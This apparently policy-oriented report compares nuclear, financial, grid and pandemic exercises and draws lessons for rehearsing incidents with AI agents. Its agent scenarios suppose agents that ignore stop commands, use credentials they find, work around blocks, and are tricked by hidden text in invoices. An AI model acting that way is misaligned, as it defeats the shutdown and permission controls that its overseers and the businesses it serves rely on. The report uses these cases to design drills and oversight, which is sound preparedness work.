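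Plants have faced only mild penalties for failing these exercises. A plant that fails must quickly put temporary measures in place and then correct the weakness. All eight ineffective exercises led to Green findings, the mildest of the NRC's four colours, which require no further action by the regulator once the plant has fixed the problem. This leniency may encourage plants to be open about weaknesses, but it still seems odd to rate a failure to defend a nuclear reactor, even in an exercise, as having "very low" security significance. Outsiders can't judge whether the grades were fair, because the NRC keeps the details secret to avoid helping real attackers.

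Critics have argued about advance notice and realism for decades. In 2003 the GAO found that plants had added guards or barriers for earlier exercises. It also found that the mock attackers had no training in how terrorists operate and carried unrealistic weapons such as rubber guns. The NRC redesigned the programme in 2004, but that year the industry's trade association hired Wackenhut, which guarded nearly half of the plants, to supply the mock attackers.

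The plant needs advance notice because it has to bring in a second guard force, and because a surprise mock attack on a site with armed guards could get someone killed. But if everyone knows the date, the exercise tests guards who are rested and expecting trouble. Inspectors can preserve some surprise by keeping the attack plan secret.

The NRC is now giving plants more control over the exercises. On 3 April 2026 it voted to change its security inspections so that they use about half the previous resources, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Plants will help develop the scenarios, though the NRC keeps the right to review and approve them. After the 2026–2028 round, the NRC plans only to observe a single exercise that the plant itself conducts.

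In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, compares the new exercise to "a professional wrestling match". He says the industry's trade association has long wanted to replace the inspections with self-inspections. His group often criticises the NRC, but the conflict of interest he describes is real, since a plant has little reason to write an attack plan that will embarrass it. Fewer exercises will also reveal less. If a plant would fail to stop 10% of realistic attacks, one exercise has a 10% chance of exposing the problem, while two independent exercises have a 19% chance.

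An AI developer that wrote and ran its own shutdown drill would have the same conflict, even if an outside evaluator watched. The evaluator should at least choose the scenario and decide when the drill begins. Unannounced drills are much easier to justify for agents than for nuclear plants, because nobody at the wholesaler is armed and an informed observer can reverse a mistake.

### Nuclear emergency exercises since Three Mile Island

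Nuclear plants also rehearse accidents. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and state officials had to use confused and conflicting information to decide whether to evacuate people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 1980 rules made approved emergency plans for the plant and the surrounding area a condition of running a plant, and required regular exercises. Plants now normally hold a large exercise every two years with state and local authorities. The NRC evaluates the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates the off-site response.

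The most useful part for agents is how the NRC scores the first hour. When instruments show trouble, operators have 15 minutes to place the event in one of four emergency classes and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. Depending on the class, they also recommend whether people nearby should shelter or leave. The NRC calculates the share of these steps that staff complete correctly and on time in drills, exercises and real events over two years. A plant keeps its Green rating for this measure if the share is at least 90%.

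The wholesaler could copy this with its three severity levels. Each month an organiser would hand the duty manager a few short descriptions of odd agent behaviour and time how long he takes to choose the right level and ring the right person. The exercise needs no live system and takes perhaps an hour. If he gets 27 of 30 right, he scores 90%, but his true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%.

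Emergency exercises can become too predictable. A nuclear plant has to demonstrate every part of its emergency plan, so for years the typical scenario was an accident that got steadily worse until it released a large amount of radiation, and experienced players knew what was coming. In 2011 the NRC required more variety, including an attack on the plant, an emergency that escalates quickly, and one with little or no release. Planners of agent exercises could easily make the same mistake. If every scenario ends with a rogue agent, players will learn to shut everything down at the first odd payment, so in some scenarios the cause should turn out to be a clerk's typing error.

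Failure has more serious consequences here than in the mock attacks. If FEMA issues its most severe finding, the local authorities must repeat the failed part of the exercise and show that they have fixed the problem. If the NRC finds that emergency preparations no longer give reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and nobody corrects the deficiencies within four months, it must decide whether to shut down the reactor.

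### What differs, and what AI agents share

| Exercise | How often | Mandatory? | Do the responders know in advance? | Who judges | What the public sees | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | When regulators select the firm; 13 in 2025 | In practice, for selected firms | No | Hired testers, overseen by regulators | Common findings without names | Repairs under supervision |
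| DORA tests | At least every three years by default | Yes, for selected firms | No | Testers, overseen by the authority | Nothing about individual firms | Repairs under supervision |
| SIMEX | Every few years | No | Yes | The organisers | High-level findings | Nothing formal |
| GridEx | Every two years | No | Yes | Participants and organisers | General recommendations | Nothing formal |
| Force-on-force | Every three years | Yes | Yes | The NRC, until it hands over after 2028 | Counts of results, no details | Repairs, usually with the mildest finding |
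| Nuclear emergency exercises | Every two years | Yes | Yes | The NRC and FEMA | Results for each plant | A repeat, and in the extreme case a shutdown |

Banks and nuclear plants need a licence to operate, so a regulator can order them to run a test and fix the problems it finds. A wholesaler needs no licence to run an invoice agent, and neither does the developer of the agent's model. Banks that use agents already have such a regulator, so compulsory live tests of agents could begin at banks without a new law. Developers would then face these tests only indirectly, through their customers.

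AI agents, like power companies, depend on shared systems. A fault in one part of the grid can black out companies that did nothing wrong, and a fault in a shared model can similarly affect firms that didn't cause it. This is a reason for even competing firms to hold joint exercises. The dependence is harder to see with agents, though. A utility knows which lines connect it to its neighbours, but the wholesaler may not know which other firms use the same model.

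Nuclear guards train against a fixed description of the attacker, and exercises for AI agents would need a similar description. A "design basis agent" might hold the invoice agent's permissions, use any password it finds, work around simple blocks and ignore requests to stop. Deployers would have to show that they can detect and contain it. Unlike human intruders, AI models change a lot in three years, as AISI's tests on the Zero Energy network showed. A test every three years would therefore be far too rare, and someone would have to revise the description at least twice a year.

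Agents also differ in how much secrecy they need. Publishing a weakness in one plant's fence or one bank's helpdesk mainly helps attackers, so the NRC and the Bank of England have good reason to release only totals and common findings. The same applies to the wholesaler's shared bank credential. But if a drill shows that a widely used model keeps working after a stop command, every firm that runs the model needs to know, including those that took no part in the drill.

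## Whether exercises improve the response to real events

There is little good evidence that exercises improve the response to a real emergency, although banks, power companies and nuclear plants have held them for decades. Much of the research comes from hospitals and public health agencies, and most of it measures how participants felt afterwards. Official inquiries into disasters are more informative, because they can show that a failure had been predicted in an earlier exercise.

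### What researchers have measured

Evaluators often judge training on the four levels of the Kirkpatrick model. *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses during a competitive tabletop exercise* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the model to study a tabletop competition for 90 nurses. The table applies the levels to the wholesaler.

| Level | Example at the wholesaler | Evidence from health and disaster exercises |
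|---|---|---|
| Reaction | The players say they feel better prepared | Plentiful and mostly positive |
| Learning | The IT lead can list every credential the agents hold | Some tests before and after |
| Behaviour | She revokes the right ones six months later | Few studies |
| Results | A real incident does less damage | Very little beyond participants' own accounts |

Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies of health-emergency exercises. Participants felt better prepared and understood their own and their partners' roles better, and organisations found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on a real emergency, and it was unclear whether the benefits lasted.

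Later reviews haven't filled this gap. A 2025 review for public health agencies, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, screened those 86 studies and 353 other search results but kept only 15, partly because its subject was narrower. In October 2026, *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* mapped the public evidence on health security in Europe. Of 21 observations about exercises and learning, seven included evidence from a completed exercise and one from a real event.

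Participants' ratings are poor evidence that an exercise improves the response to real events. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared after a pandemic tabletop exercise. They may have been right, but a good exercise can also lower people's confidence. For example, the wholesaler's staff should feel less prepared if they discover that nobody can list the agents' credentials.

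Some researchers have measured performance instead. *Combining performance and outcome indicators can be used in a standardized way* compares two full-scale aircraft-accident exercises with the same set-up, held in 2008 and 2010. Trained evaluators gave the command at the scene 3 points in the first and 15 in the second. They scored the simulated patients' outcomes separately, which is sensible because patients can die even when the command post is well organised. The study was designed to show that such scoring was feasible, and two exercises can't establish that the first one caused the improvement.

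*Disaster exercises to prepare hospitals for Mass Casualty Incidents* (Verheul, Dückers and colleagues, 2018) compared evaluation reports from Dutch hospital crisis teams at two times and couldn't establish that the teams had learned from taking part in exercises. This is weak evidence against exercises, since the reports depend on what each evaluator chose to write down, but it shows that an ordinary after-action report proves little.

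Cheap exercises may teach nearly as much as expensive ones. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that simplified simulations of mass-casualty incidents produced many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises. The finding is about what staff learned, so it doesn't show whether either kind of exercise helps in a real disaster.

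*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East and Africa* reports that countries that had exercised together said this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. This self-report is the closest thing in this research to evidence from a real event. Countries that exercise together probably also have closer contacts and more interest in preparedness, which could explain a better response, and few officials would report that their own exercise didn't help.

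### Cybersecurity and the cost of a breach

The evidence for cybersecurity tabletop exercises seems no better. There seems to be no controlled study showing that firms running them contain real intrusions faster. Vendors cite surveys of breach costs. In 2022, for example, IBM put the average cost at $3.26 million for organisations with a response team and a tested plan, and $5.92 million for those with neither.

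The link between testing a response plan and lower breach costs is only a correlation. A firm that tests its plan usually also has more security staff, better monitoring and more careful management, any of which could reduce the cost. Surveys can also mislead because they count only the breaches that firms discover. Suppose two firms each suffer two breaches costing $1 million and one costing $9 million. The firm with good monitoring discovers all three and reports an average of about $3.7 million. The other notices only the large one and reports $9 million. The survey makes the first firm look much better at responding, even though both lost the same amount.

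### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies took part in an exercise about a fictional hurricane called Pam. In the exercise's scenario, the storm flooded New Orleans and left 200,000 to 300,000 people needing evacuation after landfall. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina, describes what happened between the exercise and Katrina.

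Planners had asked FEMA for money in 2000. When the money finally arrived, they had only weeks to prepare, so they used the exercise to write a plan instead of testing one. To save money, they left out evacuation before landfall, which the state believed it was already handling. FEMA then postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel.

In July 2005, participants worked out that they would need 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall. A New Orleans official told them the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the buses. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan to FEMA on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck.

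Even so, Pam is a credible example of an exercise that helped. Rescuers during Katrina used a "lily-pad" method, in which one team took people to the nearest dry ground and another was supposed to take them on to a medical triage site. Planners had worked on these triage sites in the Pam workshops. The president of IEM, the contractor that ran the exercise, told the Senate that Pam had helped save lives.

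She had an interest in saying so, since FEMA had committed more than $1.5 million to the project, but stronger evidence shows that the plan influenced the response. Rescuers took people to two of the three triage sites the workshops had envisioned. Before landfall, the night manager at the federal coordination centre searched the draft plan and found tasks that nobody had dealt with. It is harder to establish whether the plan saved lives, because rescuers without a plan might also have left people on the nearest dry ground.

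The method failed where planning had stalled. Many people waited for days on dry ground without food or water because there were no vehicles to take them further. IEM's president also testified that nobody had trained with the plan before Katrina. Pam is therefore evidence that an exercise can produce a useful plan, but not that rehearsing a plan makes people better at carrying it out.

### Cygnus and Alice before Covid-19

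Britain's Exercise Cygnus took place in October 2016, more than three years before Covid-19 arrived. Over 950 people responded to a fictional influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population. According to *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's Covid-19 inquiry (Hallett, 2024), the exercise found that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic.

Ministers discussed pandemic influenza four months later, but nobody at the meeting referred to that conclusion. They set up a board to follow up, and its work plan covered hospital triage, social care and draft emergency legislation. Some of this was useful, and officials later adapted the draft bill into the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the work lacked staff and money, its deadline slipped by a year, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

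An earlier exercise, Exercise Alice in February 2016, was closer to what happened. Health officials practised for an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. They discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people and listed 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department was responsible for assigning the actions but never did, and it completed neither the briefing nor the comparison. In September 2020, it acknowledged that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' responses might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

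A 2015 exercise on Ebola had a better outcome. It raised serious doubts about whether specialist hospitals could treat several patients at once. Soon afterwards, the health service created a programme that set up four two-bed treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases. Hallett considers the programme a success for small outbreaks. However, a witness for NHS England said it was created mainly because of the continuing threat of diseases such as MERS and avian influenza, so it might have happened without the exercise.

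South Korea and Taiwan had prepared much better for mass testing, and both had learned from real coronavirus outbreaks. Governments may be more willing to spend money after a real outbreak than after an exercise. If the same is true of incidents involving AI agents, those of 2026 could improve preparedness more than tabletop exercises do.

### Crimson Contagion

The US health department, HHS, held a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion in 2019. The main part ran from 13 to 16 August (City of Chicago, 2019). In the scenario, an influenza virus spread from China and was expected to make 110 million Americans ill. The draft findings revealed widespread confusion, according to a New York Times report cited by Government Technology. States also struggled to request federal resources because no standard, well-understood process existed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Crimson Contagion*.

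HuffPost relays the newspaper's criticism that the Trump administration did little about the lessons, but HHS had little time to act. Its draft report is dated October 2019, and the final version, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading.

GAO's *Biodefense After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) counted 74 US interagency exercises on biological incidents from 2009 to 2019. GAO analysed more than 500 findings from 19 reports on exercises and real incidents. It concluded that agencies did not routinely work together to look for patterns and root causes, so they could keep rediscovering the same problems.

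Crimson Contagion may still have helped the people who took part. Dozens of participants came from Connecticut's health department, and many of them later led the state's response to Covid-19. Comparing participating states with others might reveal an effect, but the evidence would be weak because states that joined may already have been better prepared.

### How exercises mislead

Planners tend to base exercises on emergencies they already have a plan for. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion both assumed influenza. None of the British exercises tested a response to a new disease on a pandemic scale, so nobody practised mass testing or lockdowns. Cygnus also started in the seventh week of its pandemic, too late to practise stopping the virus early. A firm with a good ransomware plan could make the same mistake by making a hacker the cause of the incident in every AI agent exercise.

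An exercise can also succeed only because success is written into the script. The draft plan from the Pam workshops stated that the federal transport function "will provide transportation of rescued victims", but did not settle where the vehicles would come from. Players at the wholesaler could similarly assume that the developer will hand over the trajectories when asked, unless the facilitator asks to see the relevant contract clause.

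An exercise and its findings may not reach the people who would have to respond to a real event. Only 8 of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus. The association representing local councils obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another body went to court, and didn't learn of Exercise Alice until 2022. At the wholesaler, an exercise for directors would teach little to the clerk who is alone with the agents at seven in the morning.

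Follow-up work can reassure leaders even when it has stalled. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry he had been reassured that a "resourced structure" was acting on Cygnus, but a senior official had warned in 2017 that the programme lacked resources. An exercise with no follow-up can therefore be worse than no exercise if a director stops asking about the problem because they believe someone is fixing it.

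Hallett still concludes that the advantages of major exercises outweigh the costs, and recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Governments would have to publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Such deadlines would have helped with Alice and Cygnus, though exercises for AI agents would need shorter deadlines.

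### What a study of agent exercises should measure

Researchers could get better evidence with agents because the harness and the bank record what happens, and a drill can repeat the same incident at many firms. A good study would randomly assign firms to rehearse now or a year later. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the breach surveys, which is that careful firms are more likely to choose to rehearse.

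The firms that wait should spend the same time on another useful task, such as listing their agents' credentials and emergency contacts. Otherwise the study would only show that spending an afternoon on agents helps. Pam's main benefit came from planning, so making the list might help as much as the exercise.

Six months later, the researchers would run the same unannounced live drill at every firm and take the response times and false stops from logs. The people judging the response shouldn't know which firms had rehearsed. The researchers should also check how many of the problems found in each exercise the firm had fixed, because a questionnaire can't establish this.

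Suppose half of the firms that haven't rehearsed stop every agent within 30 minutes, and rehearsal raises this to 70%. A study would need about 93 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GridEx attracts more than 370 organisations, so a study of this size may be feasible. If firms in both groups share a vendor, its support desk may learn from the rehearsals and then respond faster to every customer, including those that haven't rehearsed. The researchers should therefore time the vendor's steps separately, or put all of a vendor's customers in the same group.

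Real incidents would be too rare to be the main measure. If 2% of firms had a serious incident each year, a study of 186 firms would include about four a year. The researchers should still record these incidents and any near misses, and compare each firm's response with its performance in the drill. If firms that do well in drills do no better than others in real incidents, the drills aren't measuring the ability to respond to real incidents.

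## Who would run joint exercises, and what discourages taking part

The wholesaler can rehearse with its own staff, but it can't make its vendor, its bank or the model's developer join in. Somebody has to invite them, choose the scenario, collect the evidence and decide who sees the results.

| Organiser | Authority | Access to evidence | Independence | Who pays | Done or announced by December 2026 |
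|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Full, over its own staff | Its own logs | None | The company | Private rehearsals at OpenAI, Anthropic and others, reportedly |
| Frontier Model Forum | Only what members accept | What members choose to share | Low, since members run it | Members | An information-sharing arrangement |
| Federal agency | Little without a new law | Mostly what companies volunteer | Independent of companies, less so of politics | Taxpayers | CISA's two tabletops in 2024; NIST's plans |
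| Sector regulator | Can order licensed firms to take part | Licensed firms' records | High | Mostly the firms | The Bank of England's AI scenario for 2027 |
| International body | Whatever governments grant it | Depends on national law | Potentially high | Governments | Joint tests of agents, but no incident exercise |

A company that runs its own exercise can start quickly and use all of its own logs. It also decides whether to share the results, which is why outsiders know so little about AI companies' private exercises.

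The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, already has a trusted channel for sharing information between competitors. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides the Forum presented at the May workshop, lists what the channel covers: exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts to manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that splits payments when nobody has attacked it doesn't fit any of these categories well. The Forum could probably organise an exercise for developers quickly, but that exercise would not include the wholesaler or its bank.

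Among US agencies, CISA has the most experience running joint exercises, and NIST's planned community could add more. The newest candidate is the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies and infrastructure providers. But the force also has to keep the US ahead in AI, so it would be promoting the same companies whose failures its exercises would simulate.

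Joint exercises may not need a new organisation to run them. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) counts about 23 bodies that deal with incident reporting, 19 sector information-sharing centres and 7 bodies that track AI or algorithmic incidents. An existing body that its members trust could start sooner than a new one.

### Lawsuits, competitors and publicity

Suppose the wholesaler's exercise reveals that payroll and the agents share a bank credential, nobody fixes it, and the agents misuse the credential four months later. A supplier who sues can demand the after-action report in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, and use it to show that the firm knew about the problem. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise against writing the findings down, or against holding the exercise at all.

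McGregor points out that the data companies need to make AI products safer also serve as evidence in product-liability cases. This makes data on accidents harder to collect than data on attacks, on which companies already cooperate. It may also be one reason CISA built both of its exercises around cyber incidents.

Companies often commission after-action reports through their lawyers to keep them confidential, but this protection is unreliable. In 2020 a US court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Sharing a confidential report with other firms can also forfeit the protection. Aviation has a better remedy in a US law that keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although injured people can still use the underlying facts.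 A similar rule for exercises would protect the after-action report but not a participating bank's records. The rule could cover only findings that firms fix within, say, 90 days, so that it doesn't shelter firms that ignore what they learn.

Competition law is a smaller problem than many firms fear. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law. Competitors can rehearse how to stop a faulty model, but they shouldn't discuss prices or agree to boycott its developer. To help them stay within these limits, the organiser can set a written agenda and have a lawyer attend.

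Firms also worry about trade secrets and bad publicity. Banks reduced both problems by anonymising what they share. Since 2002 they have pooled records of fraud, system failures and other operational losses through ORX, an association they own. According to the Observer column, ORX's banking database holds more than one million events, all reported under common definitions. Anonymity would work well for thousands of deployers, but much less well for AI developers, who are so few that the description of a serious incident may identify the company.

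### How aviation protects people who report

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA a report. Analysts read it and may call the pilot with questions. They then remove the identifying details, return the part of the form with the pilot's name, and add the anonymous account to a public database.

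The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the pilot sent the report within ten days, acted unintentionally and has had no other violation in five years. A strip returned to the pilot proves when they reported.

The system works partly because NASA can't take away anyone's licence. An equivalent for agents would need a host with no power to fine companies, so NIST's testing centre, CAISI, or an independent institute would be a better host than the FTC or a banking regulator. It should also accept reports from individuals. The person on call during the June alert at OpenAI might have reported something useful that the company would not have. However, NASA's system protects people from the regulator but doesn't protect airlines from lawsuits,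 so a similar system for agents would solve only part of the wholesaler's problem.

### Information-sharing centres and a law that keeps expiring

Companies in the same sector share warnings about attacks through information-sharing centres, known as ISACs. A bank that discovers a new attack sends the details to its centre, whose staff can remove the bank's name and warn the other members. A colour code shows how widely recipients may share the warning. Some centres also run exercises, such as the electricity industry's GridEx. The electricity centre belongs to NERC, which also enforces reliability rules, so the centre has to keep what members tell it from NERC's enforcement staff.

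In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of an attack, or ways to defend against one, after removing irrelevant personal data. It shields them from lawsuits and antitrust liability for sharing, preserves any legal privilege, and bars regulators from using the information to take action against them.

Congress let the law lapse in October 2025, revived it in November, and early in 2026 extended it only to 30 September, so companies would need to check that it is still in force before relying on it. Even if it is, it would cover only part of an agent exercise. Hidden text that tricks invoice agents would probably count as a sign of an attack, but the finding that a duty manager waited forty minutes to stop the agents probably would not.

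### Large laboratories and ordinary deployers

A large laboratory has the weights and trajectories of its own agents and can stop them. The wholesaler would bring only its mail logs, its bank records and a contact phone number to a joint exercise. It should at least preserve what the agent read. Two founders of AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, note in SC Media that an outside webpage with a planted instruction may change or disappear before investigators see it. A document on a supplier's portal may also change or disappear.

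A government could also order a stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July by a Democrat and a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to shut down or slow a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). If the department ordered a shutdown, thousands of deployers would lose agents that had caused no harm. An exercise on such an order should include some of these deployers, because an AI company alone can only rehearse carrying it out.

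For everyday incidents, contracts matter more. The Observer column lists independent test results relevant to the buyer's use, access to evidence after an incident, and a right to suspend the agents while the vendor fixes a problem. The wholesaler could make these terms more specific:

- The vendor keeps trajectories for a year and hands them over within 24 hours of a request.
- Its emergency desk stops the agents when the duty manager asks, without waiting for a director.
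- It warns the wholesaler about faults that appear at other customers.
- Its real support staff take part in one exercise a year.

A small buyer can't impose this on a large vendor. According to the column, vendors will likely build to the terms that the largest buyers demand, and smaller firms will benefit. Governments are also large buyers, and McGregor notes that they have their own interest in collecting records of failures.

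Separate exercises for each customer would also take more of the vendor's time than pooled ones. If 500 customers each wanted two support staff for two hours a year, the vendor would need 2,000 staff hours. Four pooled exercises a year, each with ten staff for eight hours, would take 320.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Some incidents will cross national borders where no contract applies. American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, but the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic concern and changed the subject to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In 2026 the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system on 20 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed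 an AI incident alert system to China*. Five days later the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a matching Chinese statement.

The two governments have not published a threshold for sending an alert, and experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ones in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that closes a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents,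 because a government can't send an alert about an incident it doesn't know about.

On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that mentioned this. The governments set the next dialogue for 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear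 whether it took place or what the governments decided.

The first joint exercise could be very small, and neither side would have to reveal anything about its models. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have long exchanged routine test messages. American and Chinese staff could do the same every week. Once a month, they could add a fictional incident and time how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

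### The scientists' letter

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, which the signatories eventually want made public. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they consider voluntary commitments insufficient and want such models cut off from outside networks at first. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) summarises a more flexible principle for models that do go online: the more a model is allowed to do, the better people must be able to predict whether its actions would cause a security breach. Deployers need this second principle more, because agents that do work such as paying invoices need a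 network connection.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. He may be right, but engineering failures are also a reason to want engineering standards for containment. A harder objection is that an international body can see only what governments let it see. Until 11 October, the Trump administration was blocking US laboratories from giving early access to their models even to the AISI in Britain, a US ally.

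### An investigation board and the accord's auditors

The quality of scenarios drawn from past incidents depends on how well those incidents were investigated, and the companies now mostly investigate themselves. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would create a board that could subpoena witnesses and evidence. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* says the president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them. The board could not regulate anyone, but it would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It would also examine failed incident responses and run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses.

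The combination is sensible because people can report small problems safely while the board compels evidence about large ones. But the board would concentrate on federal systems and critical infrastructure, so it would probably never look into the wholesaler's payments. An earlier federal panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had no subpoena power, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. A board created by statute would be harder to remove.

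The White House accord of 29 September relies on auditors instead. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the six companies have since promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance. Auditors would learn more from watching a shutdown drill than from only reading the shutdown policy, but nothing announced so far requires a drill.

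The accord could still have legal effects. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), warns that voluntary commitments can shape what people later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A developer that never rehearsed a shutdown might then have trouble defending itself in court, which gives it a reason to rehearse despite the risk of discovery.

### Voluntary or mandatory

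Voluntary exercises can be more candid, because players who expect a fine will recite the plan and their lawyers will choose an easy scenario. The organiser of a voluntary exercise can also rewrite the scenario a month after a new model appears, while a regulation may take years to change. GridEx shows that hundreds of organisations will take part without being ordered to. The Frontier Model Forum also warns in its slides that mandatory reporting deadlines can be too short for a thorough analysis, and that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the ability to respond.

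The firms with the most to hide can stay away, and even a well-meaning firm may lose money by taking part. Suppose an exercise costs a vendor €40,000 and saves it €30,000 in expected losses, but also saves each of its fifty customers €2,000. The vendor and its customers would together gain €90,000, but the vendor would lose €10,000, so it declines. The customers could cover that loss for €200 each, but each would prefer the others to pay. People outside the contract, such as the supplier in Turin, have no say in the decision.

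Companies can also narrow their voluntary commitments. Tamindir cites a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to limit what outside evaluators may do with the information they gather, only weeks after agreeing to give them access.

Making participation compulsory and protecting participants who speak candidly would remove much of this conflict. A law could require developers of widely used models to join one exercise a year, run by a body that can't fine them, and to fix any dangerous problems it finds by a set date. Ordinary deployers could be exempt from the law and take part through their contracts instead, since a legal duty would cost many of them more than any damage their agents could plausibly cause.

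Such a law looks unlikely in the US for now. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a measure that would impose a duty of care on AI developers and let government auditors test their products, but Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass. In November, Trump still opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Most American deployers can therefore get their vendor to join an exercise only by writing it into the contract.
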